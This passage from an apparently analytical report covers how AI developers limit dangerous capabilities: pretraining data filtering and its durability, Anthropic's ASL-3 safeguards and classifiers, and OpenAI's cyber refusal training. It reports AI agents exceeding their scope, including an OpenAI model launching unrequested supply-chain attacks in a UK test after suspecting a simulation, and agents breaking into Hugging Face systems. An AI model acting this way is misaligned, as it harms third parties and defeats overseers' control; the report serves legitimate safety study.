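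The researchers expressed results as a compute ratio, the share of a normal training run that an ordinary model needs to predict a subject equally well. A ratio of 1 means no loss of knowledge, and 0.5 means the ordinary model reached the same level halfway through training. When the researchers removed the labels from half of the data, GRAM had a ratio of 0.60 on the subjects meant to be removed, compared with 0.85 for filtering, because the filter let unlabelled hazardous documents through as general text. Real labels are often incomplete, so this may be GRAM's most useful advantage. However, the experiment removed labels regardless of content, while a real classifier is likely to miss the same kinds of document repeatedly.

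GRAM had less of an advantage over LoRA, a simpler method in which the developer trains a model on filtered data, freezes it, and then trains a small set of extra weights for each hazardous subject. LoRA matched GRAM in most tests but did worse when several subjects were switched on together or labels were missing.

The researchers repeated the main comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As size increased, models with a subject removed fell further behind ordinary models of the same size. But Roland and colleagues noted that the larger models still knew more about the removed subjects than the smaller ones did. This makes the trend less reassuring, because capability thresholds depend on what a model can do, not on how far it trails an ordinary model. The results at the two largest sizes also come from a single run each, and one GRAM result at 5 billion parameters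 was out of line with the rest.

Rathi and Radford saw a similar trend with token filtering and warned that it might reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from a handful found with a search tool. The largest model of known size in these text experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than gpt-oss-120b has. Anthropic said it had not applied GRAM to any production model and was not sure it ever would.

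### What ordinary science loses

A developer that filters out weapons knowledge will want to keep the biology and chemistry that its customers use. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter did the most damage to these subjects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists filtering errors, damage to data quality and high costs among the obstacles to filtering.

The *Deep Ignorance* filter was deliberately broad. According to Shilov and colleagues, it had a recall of 98 percent but a precision of 44 percent, so more than half of the text it flagged was not the intended material. The models' good results outside biology show that this did little harm there, but they are weaker evidence about specialised biology, where a biologist would notice the loss. *Deep Ignorance* cautions that removing so much text might affect a model in ways that standard tests miss, although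 it regards better precision as an engineering problem that others could solve.

The Wikipedia experiment shows how neighbouring subjects overlap. Shilov and colleagues tested a narrow filter that removed only biology articles and a broad one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The narrow filter left some biology in articles on the other subjects, yet the model became worse at predicting those articles. The broad filter removed more biology and did more damage.

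Filtering individual tokens reduces this side effect, but Rathi and Radford still found slightly lower biology scores after they removed medical knowledge. A vaccine researcher's knowledge of a virus is harder to separate from an attacker's than medicine is from biology. Both Anthropic and Roland et al. accepted that some hazardous abilities may be too closely tied to useful ones for any method to separate them cleanly.

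### How durable the removal is

Researchers agree that filtering resists retraining better than removing knowledge afterwards, but their estimates of the difference vary widely. Two studies, one by Shilov and colleagues and the other by Rathi and Radford, compared filtered models with models treated by RMU, the unlearning method from 2024. Both measured how much retraining each model needed to match one that had seen all the data.

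| Study | Largest model tested | Knowledge removed | Retraining needed, relative to a model altered after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion parameters | Hazardous biology | More than 10 times |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters | Biology | 6.5 times with a narrow filter, 7 times with a broad filter or removable weights |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion parameters | Medicine | 1.5 times with document filtering, 13 times with token removal |

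The ratios are not directly comparable because the studies used different subjects and tests, and *Deep Ignorance* also used different alternative methods. But the low figure for document filtering in the third study suggests that the advantage is not always as large as *Deep Ignorance* implied. The retraining tests for GRAM provide little evidence about a determined attacker, since Roland and colleagues used only about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 600 times less than in *Deep Ignorance*. They expected an attacker with much more data to partly recover the knowledge even from filtered models.

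*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) questions what slow retraining proves. Two models can give identical outputs with different internal numbers. In the attention layers, for example, a model multiplies one set of numbers by another, so doubling the first set and halving the second leaves its answers unchanged. But such a change can alter how quickly the model learns from further training. The researchers found that an adjustment to these layers requiring little computation could make the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model slower to retrain than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had been trained on all the hazardous text.

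Part of the filtered model's resistance to retraining may therefore come from how its weights happen to be arranged, so a developer cannot treat the number of retraining steps as a direct measure of how much knowledge it has removed. The model still showed no knowledge of the missing biology before retraining, when it scored no better than chance on the harder test.

Filtering may also be less durable outside ordinary text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), also from October, examines models that learn from protein sequences and can predict the effects of mutations. The researchers found that an attacker could reverse the filtering at relatively low cost. Their sequences came from public sources, where an attacker could presumably find them too. They concluded that developers need other safeguards, such as controls on access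 to the models or the data. They did not release their own models.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen filtering by combining it with unlearning during pretraining. They regularly interrupted training on filtered text to show the model some of the unwanted material and adjust its weights so that it predicted that material worse. They too used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the model worse at predicting the text it was supposed to keep, though this trade-off improved as the models grew.

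## Anthropic's use of filtering, from Claude Opus 4 to January 2026

The experiment by Chen and colleagues does not show what Anthropic did with the training data for the Claude models it released. The dispute is mainly about Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025 and was the first Claude model that Anthropic could not show was safely below its threshold for help with weapons.

### What the tests of Opus 4 found

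Anthropic grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous CBRN requests. ASL-3 adds stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic explained at the launch that its policy requires the higher level when a model reaches a capability threshold, or when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. The relevant threshold was close to what Anthropic later called CB-1, but it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

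Most of the tests were what Anthropic calls "rule-out" evaluations. If a model does badly on one, Anthropic can be confident that the model lacks the dangerous ability, but a good score does not prove that the model has it.

Anthropic also ran an uplift trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used only basic internet resources, while other participants also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 percent, participants with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42 percent, and participants with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent. Anthropic expressed uplift as a ratio, which for Opus 4 is

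63 / 25 ≈ 2.5

The company reported 2.53, presumably from unrounded scores. It had judged beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered the result too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

That caution was reasonable with so few participants. Both averages had a margin of 13 points either way, so the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12). The upper limit was also a poor fit for this trial, because with the control group at 25 percent, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. However, all participants made critical errors, and Anthropic regards written plans as a much weaker guide to risk than real attempts, which also need materials, practical skill and persistence.

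The other tests gave a mixed picture:

| Test | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's reference level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1, best of five attempts | 0.83 | 0.55 | Below 0.50 rules out the danger, above 0.80 points to it |
| Long virology task 2, five attempts allowed | 0.72 | 0.64 | Same |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | More than 80 percent, or 27 of 33 |
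| DNA designs that would both assemble and evade screening | None | None | At least one pathogen |

Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte also questioned the models over three days. They found that Opus 4 posed substantially greater risk in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 and applied those protections to Opus 4 as a precaution. It left Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

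Anthropic had largely made this decision before it tested the finished model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, had already shown some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. After that launch, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not established that the model needed them.

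The new protections were deployment safeguards and security measures. Anthropic put classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs, at first only for biological weapons. It also added further monitoring, rewards for people who reported jailbreaks, and a way to exempt vetted customers. The security measures included more than 100 new controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model, which would slow a thief because the model is a very large file.

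Anthropic dealt with a smaller biology problem in the same way. Opus 4 gave harmless answers to 98.43 percent of simple requests that broke Anthropic's rules, compared with 98.96 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic attributed the decline partly to the new model being more capable in biology. When it ran the biology prompts again with the classifiers on, they blocked every harmful answer. Anthropic also said that its specialists had passed test findings to the fine-tuning team throughout development, and that the team had improved the behaviour of later versions. By this account, testing influenced training, but Anthropic did not connect this with any particular finding about weapons.

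### The claim that Anthropic filtered Opus 4

In early 2026, a commenter on an online forum wrote that Anthropic had already removed some CBRN material from Opus 4's training data. The commenter said that the company had hoped to keep the model below the ASL-3 threshold, but that the model did not end up conclusively below it. If this is true, it is one of the clearest cases of a developer changing a pretraining corpus because of a weapons threshold.

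The claim is unconfirmed. The system card's passage on training data contains the same vague sentence about deduplication and classification that Anthropic later used for Opus 5, and the sentence covers both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic's table of measures adopted to meet the ASL-3 deployment requirements does not include filtering of training data. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) attributes the model's protection to harmlessness training, which had been part of ASL-2, and to the classifiers.

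These omissions are only weak evidence against the claim. Anthropic redacted the published safeguards report and withheld proprietary information, which could include the contents of a training corpus. It also had little reason to list a data filter among its deployment measures. If a filter had reduced Opus 4's knowledge of weapons, the test scores would already reflect this, and Anthropic would still have had to guard against misuse of whatever ability remained.

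Opus 4's scores slightly suggest that Anthropic removed weapons documents from the training data and kept general biology. The model was clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at using tools and at the long virology tasks, where most of the improvement came from designing molecular sequences. It did not improve on the 33 questions that measured knowledge of weapons. It beat the experts on 17, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an earlier model had each beaten them on 18. But a difference of one question means little, particularly as Anthropic considered the hand-graded test unreliable. Deloitte's specialists also found Opus 4's answers more accurate and complete on some weapons topics.

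Opus 4's training data included web pages from as late as March 2025, a month after Anthropic reported the Claude 3.7 Sonnet results, so Anthropic could have filtered at least the later data in response to those results. It could also have built a filter earlier as a precaution, because it expected its models to reach the threshold.

The way Anthropic tested the model also makes the outcome the commenter described plausible. Participants in the uplift trial could use Claude's Research tool, and Anthropic gave the model search tools for its knowledge tests. A model with search can look up a fact even if filtering removed it from the model's memory, so Anthropic could have removed a good deal of hazardous text without lowering the scores much.

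### Wei's case against filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, wrote on X in about January 2026 that the company had looked into filtering pretraining data to keep models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, and had decided it was not the right fit. He did not say whether Anthropic had ever filtered a released model's data, so his post neither confirms nor contradicts the claim about Opus 4.

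Wei began with what is attractive about filtering. If a model knows little about a dangerous subject, a jailbreak cannot extract the knowledge and a thief who steals the weights does not obtain it. Anthropic's other methods do not readily offer this. He then gave several reasons for deciding against it:

- Removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do.
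- Broader filtering had mixed results. More research might have improved them, but Anthropic would probably have had to remove a very wide range of biology and chemistry, which would make the models much less useful to scientists.
- Models increasingly use tools to do their own research, so what they learned in pretraining matters less.

On the last point, Wei added that Anthropic had "tried to filter this kind of data as well" without gaining enough assurance. He may have meant training examples of models doing research, or search results.

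Wei preferred Constitutional Classifiers, the kind Anthropic had deployed with Opus 4. Anthropic writes rules about permitted and prohibited uses, has a language model generate examples of each, and trains the classifiers on those examples. Wei thought the classifiers gave strong protection and were easier to adapt to new threats and jailbreaks. He acknowledged that filtering might make more sense for other dangers, such as those posed by papers on how developers control their AI systems, where removing the text would harm legitimate users less.

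Anthropic's own tests support Wei's point about speed. The company could produce an updated classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in an hour or two, although deploying it might take days. After Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. By contrast, a change to a pretraining filter takes effect only when the developer trains a new model.

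However, classifiers also block some legitimate scientific work. The same update raised the share of harmless questions wrongly blocked in one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Anthropic thought that more examples of harmless biology would probably correct this. It can also switch the classifiers off for a vetted laboratory, but that does not help if the model never learned what the laboratory needs.

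### What the replies added

A co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, speaking personally, replied that Wei's account was useful but left out too much to settle the matter. Wei had not described the filter, which might have been a simple word list or a system with several stages, and he had given no figures comparing the loss of dangerous ability with the loss of ability in related science. The co-author also asked whether Anthropic had used exam-style questions or more realistic tasks, and whether it had run all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

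Chen and colleagues answer a few of these questions, at least for one set of experiments. Anthropic did train models on filtered data, and the modest effect of its classifier is consistent with Wei's remark about narrow filtering. But their study gave a fairly favourable impression of the method, so another participant in the discussion wondered what had changed since August. Wei's "mixed results" from broader filtering presumably came from unpublished Anthropic work.

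Lack of money is unlikely to have prevented small experiments. One participant estimated that training a model with 6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000. The estimate is reasonable. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter and token:

6 × (6 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 1.8 × 10²²

If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ of these operations a second, the run takes about 12,500 chip-hours, or $25,000 at $2 an hour. Anthropic could have afforded many such runs. But small runs cannot show whether a far larger model would infer the missing facts from the rest of its training, as some participants suspected.

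#### The cost to science

The co-author disagreed with Wei most about how much science a developer would have to give up. *Deep Ignorance* found that replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology prevented most of the damage to the model's knowledge of harmless biology. The filtered model did not do notably worse on MMLU's biology questions, which the co-author took as a sign that a model could keep a roughly college-level understanding of biology.

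This is good evidence about the effect on students, but poor evidence about the effect on the researchers Wei had in mind. Someone developing a vaccine needs more than college biology, and a multiple-choice exam is a weak test of whether a model can still help with such work. The co-author accepted that it would be hard to make simple filters precise. Rathi and Radford's token-level filter is more precise, but they did not test it on weapons knowledge. Wei's claim that an effective filter would greatly hinder science is therefore plausible, but no published experiment has measured that effect in a model that working biologists would want to use.

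#### One base model, two versions

The co-author also suggested that a developer could avoid the trade-off by pretraining one base model on filtered data and then making two versions of it. The general version would go through ordinary post-training and serve more than 99 percent of users. The developer would train the other version further on the removed documents and other sensitive material, then offer it only to registered users such as biologists.

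The two versions share their pretraining, so the plan avoids most of the expense that Anthropic later cited as a drawback of filtering in its post on GRAM's removable modules. The plan gets some support from the good results for LoRA, which also adds hazardous knowledge to a model pretrained on filtered data. But the developer would still have to post-train, test and secure two versions, and nobody has published a trial with a frontier model.

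The plan would not help with information that a model looks up, a weakness that *Deep Ignorance* had already shown with open-book tests. Another participant extended Wei's argument about tools, arguing that even with a perfect filter, a model with a search engine could still find the dangerous material. The developer would therefore need to monitor the model or train it not to help, and would not need the filter if it could do either reliably.

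That argument depends on the word "reliably". Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks covering a whole subject would be available on no more than one day in five to ten, which could still mean up to 73 days a year, although it expected most of them to make the model's answers worse. Classifiers also protect only the traffic they run on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms. A filter applied before training cannot be left off in this way, so it could still have some value as a second layer, even though search tools weaken it.

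#### Open weights and stolen weights

Wei's reasoning applies to companies that keep their models on their own servers. The co-author pointed out that it does not apply to open-weight models, for which the classifiers Wei preferred would be useless. The retraining experiments in *Deep Ignorance* support this distinction well.

A stolen Claude model would be much like an open-weight one. Anthropic considered the risk that someone would steal Opus 4 and make an unprotected copy widely available, but judged both the theft and the release unlikely because of its security controls. It designed those controls to stop criminals and terrorist groups, but not the most capable state attackers or sophisticated insiders, so filtering would have offered some protection where its other measures were weakest.

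### What Anthropic disclosed afterwards

Anthropic's descriptions of its training data have hardly changed since Opus 4. Its Transparency Hub, a web page that summarises its models, has almost the same sentence about deduplication and classification for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, and for Haiku 5.5, released in October (Anthropic, 2026). Because Anthropic has used the sentence for models on both sides of the ASL-3 decision, it does not help show which models, if any, had weapons data removed.

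The GRAM post is more informative. In it, Anthropic wrote that its refusal training and classifiers "don't change the knowledge stored in the underlying model", and mentioned CBRN filtering only as earlier research. This suggests that Anthropic was not relying on such a filter by mid-2026, which agrees with Wei's account. Anthropic could still have used a filter for Opus 4 and later dropped it, or used a limited one that it did not consider worth mentioning.

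For the three newest models, Anthropic again reported responding to the risk with safeguards. It treats all three as having CB-1 capabilities and uses automated classifiers to block attempts to get help with known weapons. Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards, which also limit access to biology research abilities that could do good or harm. Anthropic had decided against filtering partly to keep its models useful to biologists, but by September 2026 it was restricting some of that usefulness through safeguards around the model, which it can change without retraining.

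## OpenAI's cyber safety training, 2026

### The first model treated as High

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the model as High in biology but not in cybersecurity. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later coding model, that it expected models to cross this threshold "in the near future".

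OpenAI was already giving its coding models specialised safety training on harmful tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex both had this training, and OpenAI described GPT-5.2-Codex as very capable in cybersecurity but still below its High capability level.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity. As with GPT-5 in biology, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. Sam Altman described it less cautiously, as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

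OpenAI's developer guide, *Cyber Safety*, listed the extra safeguards that the designation required. One was training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials. Another, separate from the model's training, used classifiers to detect suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in cybersecurity.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse only clearly malicious requests because most security requests are ambiguous. It gave the example of someone who asks the model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". That person may want to repair the code or attack a system that runs it. OpenAI therefore introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted users fewer restrictions.

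Despite the rising risk, OpenAI included security in GPT-5.3-Codex's training. According to SecurityBrief Asia, the company said it had trained the model to identify software vulnerabilities. It was also restricting the use of that skill.

### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6

GPT-5.4 Thinking, released on 5 March, was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, according to AI Productivity's news article *GPT-5.4 System Card*. OpenAI extended the approach it had developed for GPT-5.3-Codex.

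The next documented change in training came after the launch of GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it had since concentrated on new training environments in which the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. Earlier safety training dealt mainly with what a model says, but an agent can do damage through its actions even if its final message is harmless, so OpenAI also trained its models to act safely. It called the new environments "semi-synthetic". In its tests, OpenAI builds environments of this kind from records of real cyber-related use, which makes them more realistic than fully invented ones.

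For GPT-5.6, the most prominent changes were outside the model. OpenAI added activation classifiers, which work much like the probe that Anthropic uses with Opus 5. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened these external safeguards for GPT-5.6 and then invested further in the model itself for Astra.

### Astra reaches Critical

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra was its first Critical model, and released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

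The most direct evidence came from long tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra built a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours, though the experts later found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain higher privileges, all within 12 hours.

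Other results were less clear. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test based on known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of them from training. On an internal version using flaws disclosed after its knowledge cutoff, Astra succeeded 31.5 percent of the time. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous generation. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both ways to qualify as Critical involve hardened targets, so the designation seems to rest mainly on OpenAI's own expert tests.

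### What OpenAI trained into Astra

OpenAI used adversarial training to make Astra harder to jailbreak. Attacker models write prompts meant to get past its refusals, and OpenAI trains the model to resist such attacks. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacker that had produced no training data, to check that the model had not just learned to resist one attacker's prompts.

OpenAI also trained Astra to follow a second, stricter refusal boundary. The standard policy allows Astra to help with most dual-use security work. OpenAI can switch on the stricter boundary for accounts it judges to be higher risk, and Astra then refuses most of that work too. Astra learned both behaviours in training, but the choice of which accounts get the stricter one is a deployment safeguard.

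OpenAI ran the following tests on the models without its outer safeguards. The first three rows show average safety scores from 0 to 1, and the last shows the share of jailbreak attempts the model refused.

| Cyber test | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations from real use | 0.928 | 0.983 | 0.970 |
| Synthetic agent tasks | 0.975 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| Semi-synthetic agent tasks | 0.963 | 0.985 | 0.997 |
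| Jailbreak attempts refused | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

Most of the improvement on the first two tests came with GPT-5.6, and Astra did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on both. Astra scored highest on semi-synthetic tasks, but OpenAI had trained on environments of that kind, so familiarity may explain part of the gain.

The jailbreak result shows the largest change, but it probably overstates Astra's improvement somewhat. OpenAI had the attacker models write prompts to defeat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. A separate test is fairer because the attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns. Astra also did better than its predecessors on that test, against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

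### Needless refusals

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones across all subjects combined. In biology, however, the share of harmless prompts that the model did not refuse fell slightly, from 98.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.8 percent for Astra.

OpenAI published no score of that kind for cybersecurity. The nearest equivalent is a set of tasks that defenders perform, which it ran with standard access and with Daybreak Blue, a form of trusted access for vetted users.

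| Share of tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised test attacks | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

A defender with standard access therefore gets almost no help with these two kinds of work, even though the model can do most of it. The Critical designation did not create this problem, because standard access was already about as restrictive for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had, however, warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended.

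### Whether the findings caused the training

OpenAI said it strengthened Astra's training because of the model's own capability and a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI said it had since trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and to respect safety restrictions. The company also paused some training runs while it improved its controls.

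The stated reason and the order of events support a causal link, but the results are weaker evidence because resistance to jailbreaks improved well beyond cybersecurity. On high-risk biology prompts, the refusal rate rose from 5.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.3 percent for Astra, a far larger gain than in cybersecurity, although Astra's biology capability level was still High. On prompts about moderate violence, it rose from 21.6 to 94.7 percent. OpenAI evidently had a better general method and applied it in every area.

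On 22 September, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had the same types of data and training as Astra. OpenAI kept both at High in cybersecurity, yet they refused 79.8 and 87.5 percent of the cyber jailbreak attempts, respectively. OpenAI may have developed the training method because of Astra and then reused it, but a model did not have to be rated Critical to receive it.

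The stricter boundary matches the risk more closely, though OpenAI trained a similar one for biology. Together, the 2026 findings probably led OpenAI to train stronger cyber refusals sooner. Some improvement would have come anyway, because OpenAI had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February.

None of this removed knowledge. OpenAI's account of Astra's training data mentions filtering to reduce personal information and says nothing about security material.

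### More permissive versions for defenders

OpenAI has also done the opposite and offered versions that refuse less. Penligent, a security company, describes GPT-5.4-Cyber as part of an effort to refuse fewer requests for legitimate security work, under stricter vetting. Daniel Vaughan's *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI* (2026), a developer's guide, describes the successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as having a "reduced refusal boundary" for users in the top access tier, who can use it to analyse malicious software. OpenAI later launched GPT-5.6-Cyber.

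The developer could make such a version by training a copy of the model further to accept more requests, which would change the copy's weights, or by running the same weights with looser filters or different instructions. Only the first method is a change in training. The Cyber models' separate names may indicate separate weights, but either method could make a model refuse fewer requests, so it is unconfirmed whether their weights differ.

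Daybreak Blue more likely works through settings. Users reach it through the ordinary models, including Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI describes trusted access as a "more permissive configuration" for the restrictions that its monitoring system adds on top of the trained refusals, which suggests looser filters on the same weights. Training may also play a part, because OpenAI says that Daybreak Blue users get "reduced cyber refusals", and Astra's stricter boundary shows that the company can train a model to switch between policies.

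Even with Daybreak Blue access, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of requests on a separate test of arbitrary advanced cyber requests. Monitoring remains on, and individual members must turn on extra account security.

### How the public version refuses

eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the standard release of Astra declines advanced security tasks, including writing exploits to prove that a flaw is real. These refusals come from both training and classifiers, which cover different requests.

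OpenAI trained Astra to refuse requests that its policy forbids outright and, for higher-risk accounts, most dual-use work as well. For other accounts, classifiers act on a wider range of requests than the training covers. A fast classifier first picks out conversations about cybersecurity or biology. A second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's policy, then decides whether to block the answer. OpenAI uses this system to stop users outside the trusted access programme from doing large-scale vulnerability research and developing more complex exploits.

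The classifiers, rather than trained refusals, probably stop most advanced dual-use requests. OpenAI's standard policy typically allows the model to help with dual-use tasks, and if Daybreak Blue only loosens the filters, they account for the rise from 2.4 to 92 percent on exploit writing. This is an inference, because OpenAI's figures do not separate trained refusals from blocked answers. If it is correct, anyone who obtained Astra's weights without the classifiers would meet few refusals on much of this work.

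### The UK test of unrequested attacks

The clearest outside evidence about the model's trained behaviour comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It examined what Astra does without being asked, rather than whether it refuses malicious users. OpenAI had also trained the model's unprompted behaviour, penalising cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks.

AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. AISI then watched for supply-chain attacks on targets outside the assignment. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. Other language models simulated every tool and website, so Astra could not reach a real system.

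On 28 September AISI reported that Astra did this more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI had published figures for Astra alone in the system card earlier that month. Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions did not specify whether internet use was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when AISI prohibited internet use more explicitly.

Astra looked worse behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in these results, but much better behaved in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI had planted tempting but forbidden targets around very hard cyber tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did.

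Skill could explain part of this. How often a model carries out such attacks depends on its ability as well as its inclination, and Astra is much better at hacking. Astra also often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the result would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in real settings. AISI was running further experiments on this question, and noted that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking out-of-scope actions in real incidents.

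Training had made Astra very good at obeying stated limits, but Astra was much less reliable when it had to work out the limits itself. In a subset of runs that AISI chose as more likely to produce the behaviour, Astra considered the scope of its task every time and still often went beyond it. It frequently asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

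## Claude models trained without cyber tasks, from April 2026

OpenAI dealt with its models' growing hacking skill mainly by teaching them when to refuse. In 2026 Anthropic also tried to limit the skill itself. In April it withheld one model from general release because the model was so good at attacking software. Anthropic then said it had tried to limit the cyber skill of its next public model, and later said it had left cybersecurity tasks out of training for the models that followed.

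### What Anthropic found in Mythos Preview

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, on 7 April 2026. Anthropic staff had been using an early version since 24 February. In tests, Anthropic found that the model could, with little human guidance, discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers.

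Some older tests had become too easy to be informative. Mythos Preview solved all 35 hacking-competition puzzles that Anthropic took from the public Cybench set, in all ten attempts at each. On CyberGym, a model reads a general description of a known flaw in an open-source program and has to trigger the flaw. Mythos Preview did this in 83 percent of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, the previous best Claude model.

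The gap was much wider when the model had to turn a flaw into a working attack, or exploit. Anthropic had worked with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, to find and fix flaws in Firefox 147. Opus 4.6 exploited those flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then turned this work into the Firefox test it later used for Opus 5. Mythos Preview wrote a full exploit in 70.8 percent of attempts in a later run, which Anthropic reported in the system card for Opus 4.8.

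Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes in the original run relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed them, the model still made at least partial progress in 85.2 percent of attempts but wrote a full exploit in only 4.4 percent, according to *Firefox 147*, an outside summary of the system card's charts. The high rate of full exploits in the original run therefore partly reflects how well the model handled those two bugs.

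Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated corporate network attack that they thought would take an expert more than ten hours. No other frontier model had completed it. But the model failed in a simulation of industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted code. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks without help.

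Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to the model only to selected partners that maintain important software, on condition that they used it for cybersecurity. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction. It also said, without mentioning training, that it would use the findings to inform the release of future Claude models and their safeguards.

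### The attempt to reduce cyber skill in Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after it published the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic wrote in the launch announcement that the new model was less advanced in cybersecurity than Mythos Preview, and that during training the company had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities".

Reducing a model's hacking ability differentially means lowering it relative to the model's other abilities, rather than making the model worse at everything, so that customers still get a model that is better at programming. This is difficult because finding a security flaw is much like finding any other bug.

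Anthropic described the efforts tentatively and did not claim that they had worked. Bathgate's press report, *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, was less cautious. It said that Anthropic claimed to have used "new techniques" and had toned down the model in the wake of Mythos. The announcement does not mention new techniques. It mentions the training next to its discussion of Mythos Preview, but does not state that one led to the other.

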